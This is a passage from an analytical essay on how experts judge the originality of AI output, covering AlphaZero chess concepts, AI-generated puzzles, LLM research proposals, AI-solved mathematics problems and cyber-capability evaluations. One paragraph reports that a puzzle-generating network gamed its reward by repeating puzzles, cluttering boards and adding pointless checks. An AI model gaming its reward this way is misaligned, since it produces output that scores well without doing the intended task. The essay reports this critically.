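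make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t,

where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a rejected one. In practice the inequality needs some margin, because a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, and subtracting their values for the rejected line from their values for the chosen line gave (2, 0, −1) in one comparison and (2, −1, 1) in another. The first activation is higher in the chosen line both times, while the third is higher once and lower once. The solution with the smallest total size of weights puts all the weight on the first activation. Keeping this total small tends to set most weights to zero. The real layers were much larger, and one had 16,384 activations.

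The researchers searched two layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. They measured variety by rank, the number of independent directions needed to describe all the positions. In the 19th layer, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. This is only weak evidence of new ideas, because AlphaZero's network had learned from its own games and may just have represented them in more detail.

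### Two filters

Many of the directions found in this way were useless or already familiar, so the researchers first tested whether each one represented a teachable concept. For each direction, they collected positions in which it separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the best moves in these positions, trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the others. For comparison, they also trained the earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students improved faster when trained on examples of a concept than when trained on random positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

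The second filter asked whether the idea was new relative to human games. The researchers took the main directions of variation in human games and tried to rebuild v from the first k of them. They did the same with AlphaZero's games and compared the errors:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

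This test of newness is objective, and unlike a search for unrecorded moves, it can compare different positions that share an idea. But it shows only that the idea is less typical of the sampled human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Grandmasters may know an idea well but seldom get to use it. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which may have favoured AlphaZero's side of the comparison.

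### Four grandmasters before and after

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024. The published version doesn't link the names to the scores.

Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. Next, the player saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations. Finally, the player tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

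| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published table gives the fourth player a gain of only 6%, apparently because it divides both scores by 16.

All four grandmasters improved, but the gain is less certain than the paper suggests. After studying the examples, players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would improve about 5% of the time. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12, which makes the gain about seven standard errors. But given the reported numbers of gains and losses, the standard error must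 be at least about 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors. The player who improved most also started with no correct answers, so could not have done worse.

The researchers compared their artificial students with others trained on random positions, but they had no control group for the grandmasters. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player may have learned only to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they argue that such experienced players already look for unusual ideas. They could have checked this with the same four players by testing each one on some concepts whose examples only another player had studied. If scores had risen just as much on those, the players would have learned a general habit rather than particular concepts.

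In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and get the better position. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the grandmaster had not seen how to combine them. The grandmaster's score on the puzzles for this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

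The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They describe the concept as using the opponent's tactical weaknesses for long-term goals, which could cover much good chess. So even if the grandmasters learned something specific, nobody has described it precisely.

The initial score is the most useful result for judging how well experts recognise ideas. Some of the best players in the world found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the positions, although they had time to analyse them in depth. Once they saw the solutions, they called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", so finding an idea was evidently much harder than appreciating it. But they knew that the solutions came from a superhuman program, and none of the solutions was fake, so the study can't show how often they would have praised a bad move that they believed was AlphaZero's.

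### Puzzles designed to surprise

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepMind project, studied surprise more directly. The researchers trained networks on Lichess puzzles, then rewarded one for generating positions with a single winning solution that was counter-intuitive. A solution counted as counter-intuitive mainly if Stockfish found it only after a deep search. The share of generated positions that met both conditions rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% among the Lichess puzzles.

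Eight strong players rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3, seeing them in random order. Experienced players had helped to select the machine-made puzzles in the booklet, while a formula chose the automatic ones.

| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Automatic selection | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
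| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |

The booklet scored only 0.09 higher than the books for creativity, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.39, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Its 0.34 advantage for fun is less likely to be due to chance. The puzzles that a formula selected scored below those from the books on all three measures. The machine could therefore produce puzzles that experts enjoyed, but people still had to pick them out.

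The network could also earn a high reward for poor puzzles. During training it sometimes produced the same puzzle repeatedly, filled the board with extra pieces, or let the defender give pointless checks that made the position harder for Stockfish but no more interesting. Feng and colleagues had to add further rules to discourage the repetition and the extra pieces, and they conclude that human experts must still be the final judges of creativity.

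*Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) reports that three authorities on chess aesthetics rarely agreed on the best puzzles in the booklet. The judges were Sadler, the grandmaster Jonathan Levitt, and Amatzia Avni, an expert on composed chess problems. They all liked one puzzle, in which White leaves both rooks where Black can take them and then moves the queen the length of the board, back to its own corner. Their other highlighted choices did not overlap. Each named only a few favourites, so even people with similar tastes would probably have disagreed somewhat, but their comments also show different standards. Sadler wanted positions that could arise from sensible play, while Levitt judged the puzzles as endgame compositions and found them not yet good enough to win prizes.

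The project's two papers differ on how positive these reviews were. Feng and colleagues call them exceptionally positive, which gives too favourable an impression. Veeriah and colleagues call them generally positive and report that the experts found some positions trivial or unrealistic and thought the collection less profound than traditional studies.

A related study, *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024), used the lines that chess engines search to predict which moves Lichess users would call brilliant. A move's strength alone was not enough to predict this, and the model was less likely to predict brilliance if a weak engine also rated the move highly. Brilliance in this sense, much like the reward for the puzzles, depends on the gap between what a weaker player would see and what a stronger one finds. The users were anonymous, and grandmasters may have different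 tastes.

If that is right, people's admiration depends partly on their own level. A move may amaze an amateur, or even a grandmaster, and still be routine for a stronger player or an engine. People also need to see the point of a move eventually, or it will just look strange.

### Perfect play that nobody can explain

Endgame tablebases contain many moves of that last kind. A tablebase stores the correct result, and usually the quickest way to reach it, for every position with a small number of pieces. A program builds it by starting from every possible checkmate and working backwards one move at a time. The results are exact, so an expert who disagrees with a correctly built tablebase is wrong.

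Ken Thompson, the co-inventor of Belle, built some of the first endgame databases. In the late 1970s he let his program defend with a rook against a queen, an ending that textbooks treated as a win for the queen. The grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win from a position in which perfect play needed 31 moves, but he failed to win within the 50 moves allowed. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position and won the rook on the fiftieth move. Like the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study, he improved with practice, but he still needed many more moves than the machine.

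Other tablebases overturned accepted theory. Since the mid-nineteenth century, experts had believed that a knight could draw against two bishops from a certain defensive position. In 1983 Thompson's tablebase showed that the bishops win, although capturing the knight can take 66 moves. Once players trusted the program, they had little choice but to accept the result, though they found it much harder to understand because many of the moves have no purpose that a player can state.

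People seem to understand almost nothing about some longer endings. Larger tablebases contain wins that take more than 200 moves, and some with seven pieces take more than 500. The chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster would play one such ending no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before. Without the tablebase, an expert watching the first hundred moves would probably think neither side was making progress.

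## Expert judgments of new ideas from current AI in research and mathematics

A strong engine or a tablebase can eventually settle whether a chess move was good, but research has no equivalent. Nobody can score a proposed experiment before it is run, and a correct proof may still contain no new idea. Experts now face both problems when they judge research proposals, calculations and proofs written by large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text.

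### Rating research proposals blind

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared proposals by people and by a machine in natural language processing, the study of programs that handle human language. They chose seven topics, such as making language models more factual, and 49 researchers each wrote one proposal. To produce the machine's proposals, they built an agent on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent collected relevant papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing where each one came from.

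The two sets of proposals had the same mix of topics and followed the same template, and a language model rewrote all of them in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the machine's proposals from the humans' were right half the time, no better than guessing. The reviewers therefore had little to judge except the ideas, whereas the Go professionals who faced Master could also notice its speed and its unbroken run of wins.

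The reviewers rated the machine's ideas as more novel than the humans' ideas, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84. Chance does not easily explain the difference, but it is modest. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so in a random pairing of one review of each kind, the machine's idea would have the higher novelty score about five times in eight. Overall quality scores were nearly the same, at 4.85 for the machine's ideas and 4.68 for the humans'. A third set, which Chenglei Si picked by hand from the machine's output, scored 5.81 for novelty and 5.34 overall.

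The human proposals were probably not the researchers' best. The 49 writers ranked their ideas, on average, in the top 43% of their own past ideas, and 37 of them thought of the idea on the spot. So the machine's ideas beat roughly middling ideas from working researchers, most of them doctoral students.

The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each proposal into two halves and used one half's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the proposals. The other half agreed with this sorting only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The same test gave 66% and 72% for reviews of finished papers at two large AI conferences. Overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but hardly with feasibility (0.10).

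Reviewers who each see only a few proposals also can't tell when a machine is repeating ideas. Only about 200 of the agent's 4,000 rough ideas on a topic were distinct, so a proposal that seemed original to its reviewers might have been one the agent produced often. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing the whole spread of machine ideas with that of ideas in published papers, instead of rating ideas one at a time.

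### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

A year later, the same group tested the first judgments by having 43 researchers carry out one idea each (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). The ideas were assigned at random within the researchers' preferred topics. Nineteen researchers received an idea from a human and 24 received one from an AI. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and worked 103 hours on average. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

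| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Machine ideas before | Machine ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The machine's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work and lower on every measure after it. The study establishes that their scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than those of the human ideas, depending on the measure. It doesn't establish that the human ideas were better, because the final gaps are small enough to be chance when each idea counts once.

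Some of that loss was to be expected. The 24 machine ideas in the second study had happened to score above average in the first, with 5.65 for excitement against 5.18 for all 49 of the agent's own top picks. The first scores were noisy, so ideas with lucky scores would tend to score lower when rated again. The 19 human ideas had started slightly below their average, so their scores would tend to rise a little. Together these effects could explain at most about a third of the difference in excitement. The researchers with machine ideas also spent less time on them, 94 hours against 113, although reviewers found both sets of projects about equally faithful to the original proposals and equally well programmed.

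The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment can't change whether somebody had the idea before. Either the first reviewers gave too much credit or the second gave too little. The second group, who reviewed finished projects, had more to read and spent about 53 minutes on each review, compared with 32 for the first group. Si and colleagues found that the second group also considered more factors and noticed weaknesses that the first had overlooked. That makes the later scores more believable, but "novelty" scores in such reviews probably also reflect some general admiration for the work, which disappointing results would reduce.

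First scores also poorly predicted which ideas would do well. They correlated only weakly with later scores in most cases, and for excitement about machine ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Correcting these false alarms took about a hundred hours of a researcher's time per idea, while a backgammon player in 1995 could check a doubtful play with a few hours of computing.

The agent used a model from June 2024, which today's models far surpass, so its average scores are little guide to what a machine can propose now. The evidence about the reviewers is less outdated. They were qualified and careful but still overrated ideas that read well.

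### Looking for the source

As in chess, an expert has to search earlier work to tell whether an idea is new. In the first study, reviewers linked to existing papers in 80 of their 298 reviews to argue that a proposal, human or machine, was not novel.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work similar to 50 research documents written by language models, rather than to judge how novel the ideas seemed. The experts concluded that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an earlier method step by step or borrowed significantly from earlier work. These documents did not acknowledge their sources, and the systems' built-in plagiarism detectors missed the copying.

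With only 50 documents, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 38%. The true share of copies among these documents could also be higher than the experts found, because finding a source confirms a copy, but a failed search does not rule one out. Researchers also reinvent old methods without knowing it, so testing whether machines copy more than people do would require an equally determined search for the sources of human proposals.

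These experts had a different task from the reviewers who had scored machine ideas highly for novelty, but they were not necessarily more skilled. Similarly, the computer experts in Friedel's 1980 puzzle probably did better than the chess experts because they knew what to look for.

### Erdős problems that were already solved

A public dispute in mathematics also began when problems were taken to be unsolved because one expert knew of no solution. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, posted that its model GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution, and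 GPT-5 had found such papers by searching the literature.

Nobody disputed that the solutions were correct. The false alarm was only about who had found them, and it ended quickly because the person who kept the catalogue saw the announcement and knew what his label meant. An "open" label on such a site, like a missing branch in a chess opening tree, reflects only what the compiler has seen. The searches were still useful because they found papers that a specialist had missed.

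A machine's solution to another Erdős problem had a very different reception. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196, which concerns "primitive" sets, meaning sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving Erdős's best-known conjecture about such sets, said the solution was from The Book. This was Erdős's name for an imaginary volume in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem.

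Lichtman knew what specialists had tried, so his praise is much better evidence of originality than a label on a website. Still, it is the opinion of one person who admires the problem, and a proof may be elegant without being original if it applies a familiar tool in the right place.

### 372 papers in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 papers on open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Ninety of the problems were on a list of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important.

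OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean for 42% of the results. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so that a small program can check that each step follows from the ones before. People still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean means the same as the original problem, and nobody had finished doing that four days after the release. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, together about 5% of the total, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

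Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' reactions from the first days. Most early contributors wrote about the results rather than the ideas behind them. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one theorem, "Quasi-Riemann", was "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of his field on the group theory list. He had expected this day to come about a year later. Henry Wilton named problems he had long cared about, but had not yet read any of the proofs in detail. After a glance, he thought the write-ups varied wildly in quality and that mathematicians would need months to check and digest them.

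Roman Sauer's comment is the most useful on originality because he recognised his own work. His favourite trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. The trick and two papers that used it, one of them his own with Sabine Braun, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as possible. Although he traced a central ingredient to a human source, he called the solutions "deeply creative" and thought the result original, because nobody had seen that the ingredient belonged there. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles had a similar experience with a bishop retreat and a queen sacrifice, which they knew separately but had not combined.

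Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, went further in an update to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026), posted three days after the release. He referred to "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers" and expected them to have many uses once human mathematicians understood them. He may be right, but he can hardly have studied 372 papers in three days, so he must have been inferring new ideas from the difficulty of the problems. That inference is reasonable for a problem that many specialists had spent years on, but much weaker for one that few people had attempted.

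Wu also noticed the opposite bias: some people were still saying that the problems solved in their own fields had not been so important. A mathematician who downgrades problems once a machine has solved them will never credit the machine with an advance. A fair judge would write down beforehand which problems matter and why they are hard.

Outsiders could not easily judge how selective the list was. Wilton complained that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems or how often it failed. Leech and colleagues say the model attempted 4,000 major open problems, which implies a success rate of about 9%, well below the 45% in an earlier announcement. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results. For the rest, a reader can't tell whether a person gave the model a useful hint, which may contain the new idea.

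### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is roughly that prime numbers never stray far from their expected frequency. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that by the next day the organisations responsible for Lean had announced that the proof passed their checks. Other mathematicians ran it independently, using several checking programs in case one contained an error. They also confirmed that the code stated the hypothesis correctly and didn't exploit a loophole in the software.

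Mathematicians usually need months to accept a major proof. Formal checking cut that to about a day for this one, without anyone having to understand the argument. The headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called the proof "unreadable to humans". In Go and chess, experts often took longest to agree that a strange move was good, whereas mathematicians agreed at once that this proof was right and then had to work out what it contained.

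For the ideas, the fullest account comes from Alpöge himself, in a letter that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length. It divides the argument into several parts:

- An older human method supplied the model. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for "function fields", where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument for that version uses multiplicity, which counts how many times over a function is zero at a point.
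- Two quite different ideas came together in a simplified "toy" setting. Alpöge describes one of them as already new and shocking.
- Alpöge chose to combine these ideas and found the right full-scale problem to apply them to.
- From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me".

Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. Multiplicity depends on differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. He and Claude were looking at chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts if X is a million. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, but added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

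That remark resembles Fan Hui's quick change of mind about AlphaGo's move 37. An idea that seems inevitable afterwards may still have been very hard to find. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

Alpöge is better placed than anyone to say where the ideas came from, but he also works for the company that made Claude, co-discovered the proof, and is plainly elated. Joel Benjamin and Murray Campbell had a similar stake when they described how Deep Blue chose its moves. Alpöge's division of credit is more persuasive than his praise, because he names an older source and claims some of the steps for himself. An independent specialist could check that division by listing the main steps of the proof and searching the literature for each one.

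He also expected others to simplify the proof massively, "likely immediately". If he is right, the 17 million lines are a poor measure of the argument's depth, and a shorter version should make it much easier to see which steps are new.

The proof may be an early case of adoption. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result related to Stepanov's method, from OpenAI's release of 6 October, and ends on 16 November. If he and Claude built on that result, they applied an idea from a rival company's machine to the most famous problem in mathematics within six weeks. Go professionals needed more than two years to absorb much of what they had seen in AlphaGo's play. But a machine did much of the adopting this time, so the speed is weak evidence of how quickly human mathematicians can learn from such work.

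The Riemann proof came during a run of such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, alone or with people, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. In mid-2025, the headline news was still gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. A change of that size can be seen without an expert's sense of novelty.

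The number of solved problems is weak evidence of originality, but the kind of result also matters. Only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's release (21%) were counterexamples, and Leech and colleagues describe most of the results as general proofs. This weakens a common reason for doubting originality, which is that a machine might disprove many conjectures merely by searching huge numbers of cases for a counterexample. Finding a counterexample can also take a good deal of imagination.

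Published tests suggest that machines can't yet replace people in judging what is new. In the 2024 study of research ideas, the best automatic judge agreed with the human reviewers' sorting 53% of the time, less often than the reviewers agreed with each other. *Measuring the Gap* cites later work in which language models' reviews focused on technical validity and gave too little weight to novelty. Today's models may do better, but a model that is good at finding technical errors won't necessarily be good at judging whether an idea is new.

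### Physics answers that experts first marked wrong

Theoretical physicists seldom write their arguments in a form that a computer can check. Harvard (2026) describes a calculation that four physicists did with OpenAI's models. One of them, Alex Lupsasca, also worked for OpenAI and thought the problem would probably be too hard for the models. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then took a week to break down the solution, check the calculations by hand and write the paper. They took longer to accept the result than the mathematicians who ran the Riemann proof through Lean, but they had also worked through the argument themselves.

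A larger test shows that the experts doing such checks can themselves be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The problems adapt known techniques to new cases, and each has a numerical answer that nobody could guess. One problem is to redo a published calculation about five-dimensional black holes in four dimensions, which requires changing the equations and solving them again by computer.

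OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under three dollars each. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's answers.

This is a clear example of a miss, like Sylvester's 4-4 in backgammon, where nobody questioned the experts' usual play until a program chose a different one. The specialists had no reason to recheck their solutions until a machine gave different answers. Checks prompted by a disagreement normally leave false alarms undiscovered, but that is less of a worry here, because a wrong answer would pass only if the machine and the specialist had made the same mistake and arrived at the same unguessable number. If only weaker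 models had taken the test, the specialists might well have kept trusting their own answers, because those models made more mistakes, some of them obvious.

Astra's single failure is also debatable. The problem shows a curve and asks for an equation that produces it, and Chandra and colleagues say the intended solution involves some play on the terms of the question. None of the five systems they tested solved it. They ran each system only once, and the 95% confidence interval for 49 successes out of 50 goes down to about 89%.

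Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems, although many of them depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This makes it harder to judge whether an idea is original. In October 2025 people could see that GPT-5 had looked up the Erdős solutions, because it cited the papers. A model that reproduces a forgotten argument from memory provides no such citations and may not identify the source even when asked.

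The test measures calculation, and its problems require no great originality. The physicists behind it found current agents much weaker at choosing what to calculate. When asked for new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a human might find uninteresting. They were also not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the first one proved too hard. The physicists describe these findings as impressions from use, and the findings also depend on physicists' shared taste in problems. In 2015, a panel of Go professionals asked to name tasteless moves would probably have included the early 3-3 invasion. But taste in research is more than habit, since physicists choose problems partly for what the answers will allow others to do.

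### Comparisons with move 37

Kit Yates, a mathematician who discussed the Riemann proof on BBC radio, thinks it "might be mathematics' Move 37 moment". The subtitle of his article calls it the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably their most difficult mental work. That is a claim about AI's strength, and in Go the evidence for strength was the match result rather than Move 37 itself.

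As ideas, move 37 and the Riemann proof are only partly alike. Both surprised people who knew the field well, and in each case a human expert later found the surprising step natural. But the first commentators on move 37 suspected a mistake, and their praise grew after a win that was weak evidence for the move, whereas mathematicians knew that the Riemann proof was correct before most of them had an opinion about it. Move 37 also had alternatives that KataGo rates about as highly, so AlphaGo could probably have won without it, but the Riemann hypothesis had no other proof. Mowshowitz mentions a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo that takes a different route, but by Masullo's own account it has many problems and is far from ready.

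The proof is also less subject to selection in hindsight than move 37 was. Nobody had said before the Lee match that a shoulder hit on the fifth line would be a sign of superhuman play. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. They expected a proof much later, however. The forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was for the 2040s in July and for 2035 a week before the announcement. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters there don't keep their entries up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.

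In some ways, an endgame tablebase is more like a long formal proof than move 37 is. The tablebase and the proof both give an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute, through more steps than a person can follow. However, a tablebase contains no plan to explain. Alpöge could describe the main line of his proof in a few paragraphs, so it evidently contains ideas that people can learn.

djbinder calls the experience of Go professionals after AlphaGo perhaps the closest precedent for what mathematicians are going through, and then points out an important difference. Professionals can go on competing with each other however strong the machines become, but a theorem stays proved once somebody, or something, has proved it. The difference also affects how experts can show that they have learned from a machine. A Go player who adopts the 3-3 invasion plays it again in the next game. A mathematician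 has to use the idea on a different problem, so one could measure adoption by counting later human proofs that rely on, say, Claude's long chain of theta lifts. The proof is two weeks old, and that count has hardly begun.

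## Expert judgment in today's evaluations of AI capability

It takes years to see whether people adopt a new language model's ideas, but the company that built the model has only weeks or months to decide whether to release it. Governments and outside testers have about as long to judge the company's claims. All three mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. But people choose the tasks, grade work that no program can grade reliably, and decide how much ability is dangerous. Sometimes people also raise an alarm before outsiders have seen any results.

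### Judging whether a model can do AI research

The ability to do AI research matters more than most abilities, because a model that had it could help build stronger successors. It is also hard to measure with a benchmark. A researcher has to choose a question, design an experiment, notice when the results look wrong and decide what to do next, and a program can score only parts of this work.

Epoch AI has divided the research work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Its researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far they think current AI automates it. Critics can dispute these ratings more easily than a single overall verdict, because they can point to the specific task they think is rated wrongly. But an average of the ratings could mislead. If AI fully automated 59 of 60 equally weighted tasks and could not do the last one, the average would be about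 4.9 out of 5, yet every project that needed the last task would still have to wait for a person to do it.

Company leaders tend to give broader verdicts. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman had said artificial general intelligence was here, and that Jakub Pachocki had called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted. On 9 October Epoch AI answered the question "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Pachocki and Epoch AI could both be right, because an intern works on tasks that someone else chooses and checks.

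People with early access often give the first outside opinion. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He also remarks that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. However, he knew which model he was using, and his first example came from asking it for the most impressive thing it could make. Such a request shows the best a model can do but little about its ordinary work.

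A company can also survey the staff who use a model every day. It could ask them how likely the model is to take over a new colleague's work within three months, with no more supervision than the colleague would get. After three months, the company could check the answers by counting how many teams had let the model do so. "Is this AGI?" would be a worse question, because nobody could later score the answers.

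### A developer's alarm over hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It considered the model so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, as part of a programme of more than $100 million to secure important software.

Outsiders disagreed about whether to believe this. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted one early reaction that it "smells overhyped". The speaker's main complaint was reasonable, since outsiders could not test the model and did not know how much people had helped it. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on the question in his title. He was right to give a number, but "overstated" is too vague for anyone to score the forecast.

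Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought that the model was on trend after accounting for its greater size and the time since earlier models. He added that being able to build larger models again was effectively a break in the trend. People had made similar arguments about AlphaGo's hardware. Such adjustments help show whether a developer had better ideas, but they don't make the program any less capable.

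Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of that line. The 90% interval runs from three to 13 months, so the model was probably ahead of the trend, but the size of the jump is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

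Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, or writing code that takes advantage of a known weakness. The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious weaknesses than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. But they had also started spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same budget.

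Experts who used the model also gave mixed reports:

- Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, but said it had not found any entirely new classes of weakness.
- Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks noticed that it could chain several minor bugs into a serious attack.
- The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, saw no evidence that it found problems to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools. It had found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms.

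These reports conflict less than they seem to. Mozilla judged separately whether the model was good and whether its findings were new. Earlier AI tools had already searched curl, so even a much better tool might have found little there. None of the three ran a blind comparison between the model and older models on the same code with the same budget, which would have answered the question directly.

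Some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because people were judging different versions. An early version was about as capable as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. People who saw little difference from GPT-5.5 were sometimes right about the version they had in mind, like the Go professionals who judged AlphaGo by its October games. Scores on several of the first benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which hid the gap until harder benchmarks appeared.

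Anthropic was therefore right about exploitation, but its claim about finding weaknesses remains unproven. It raised the alarm about nine weeks before Epoch AI's analysis, but it had its own test results, so the early warning can't be credited to expert intuition. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also confirmed a step up in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and noted that performance in this field was already improving rapidly.

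### When the trend itself changes

The comparison also depends on which trend one uses. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete alone, measured by the time human experts take to do them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the projections.

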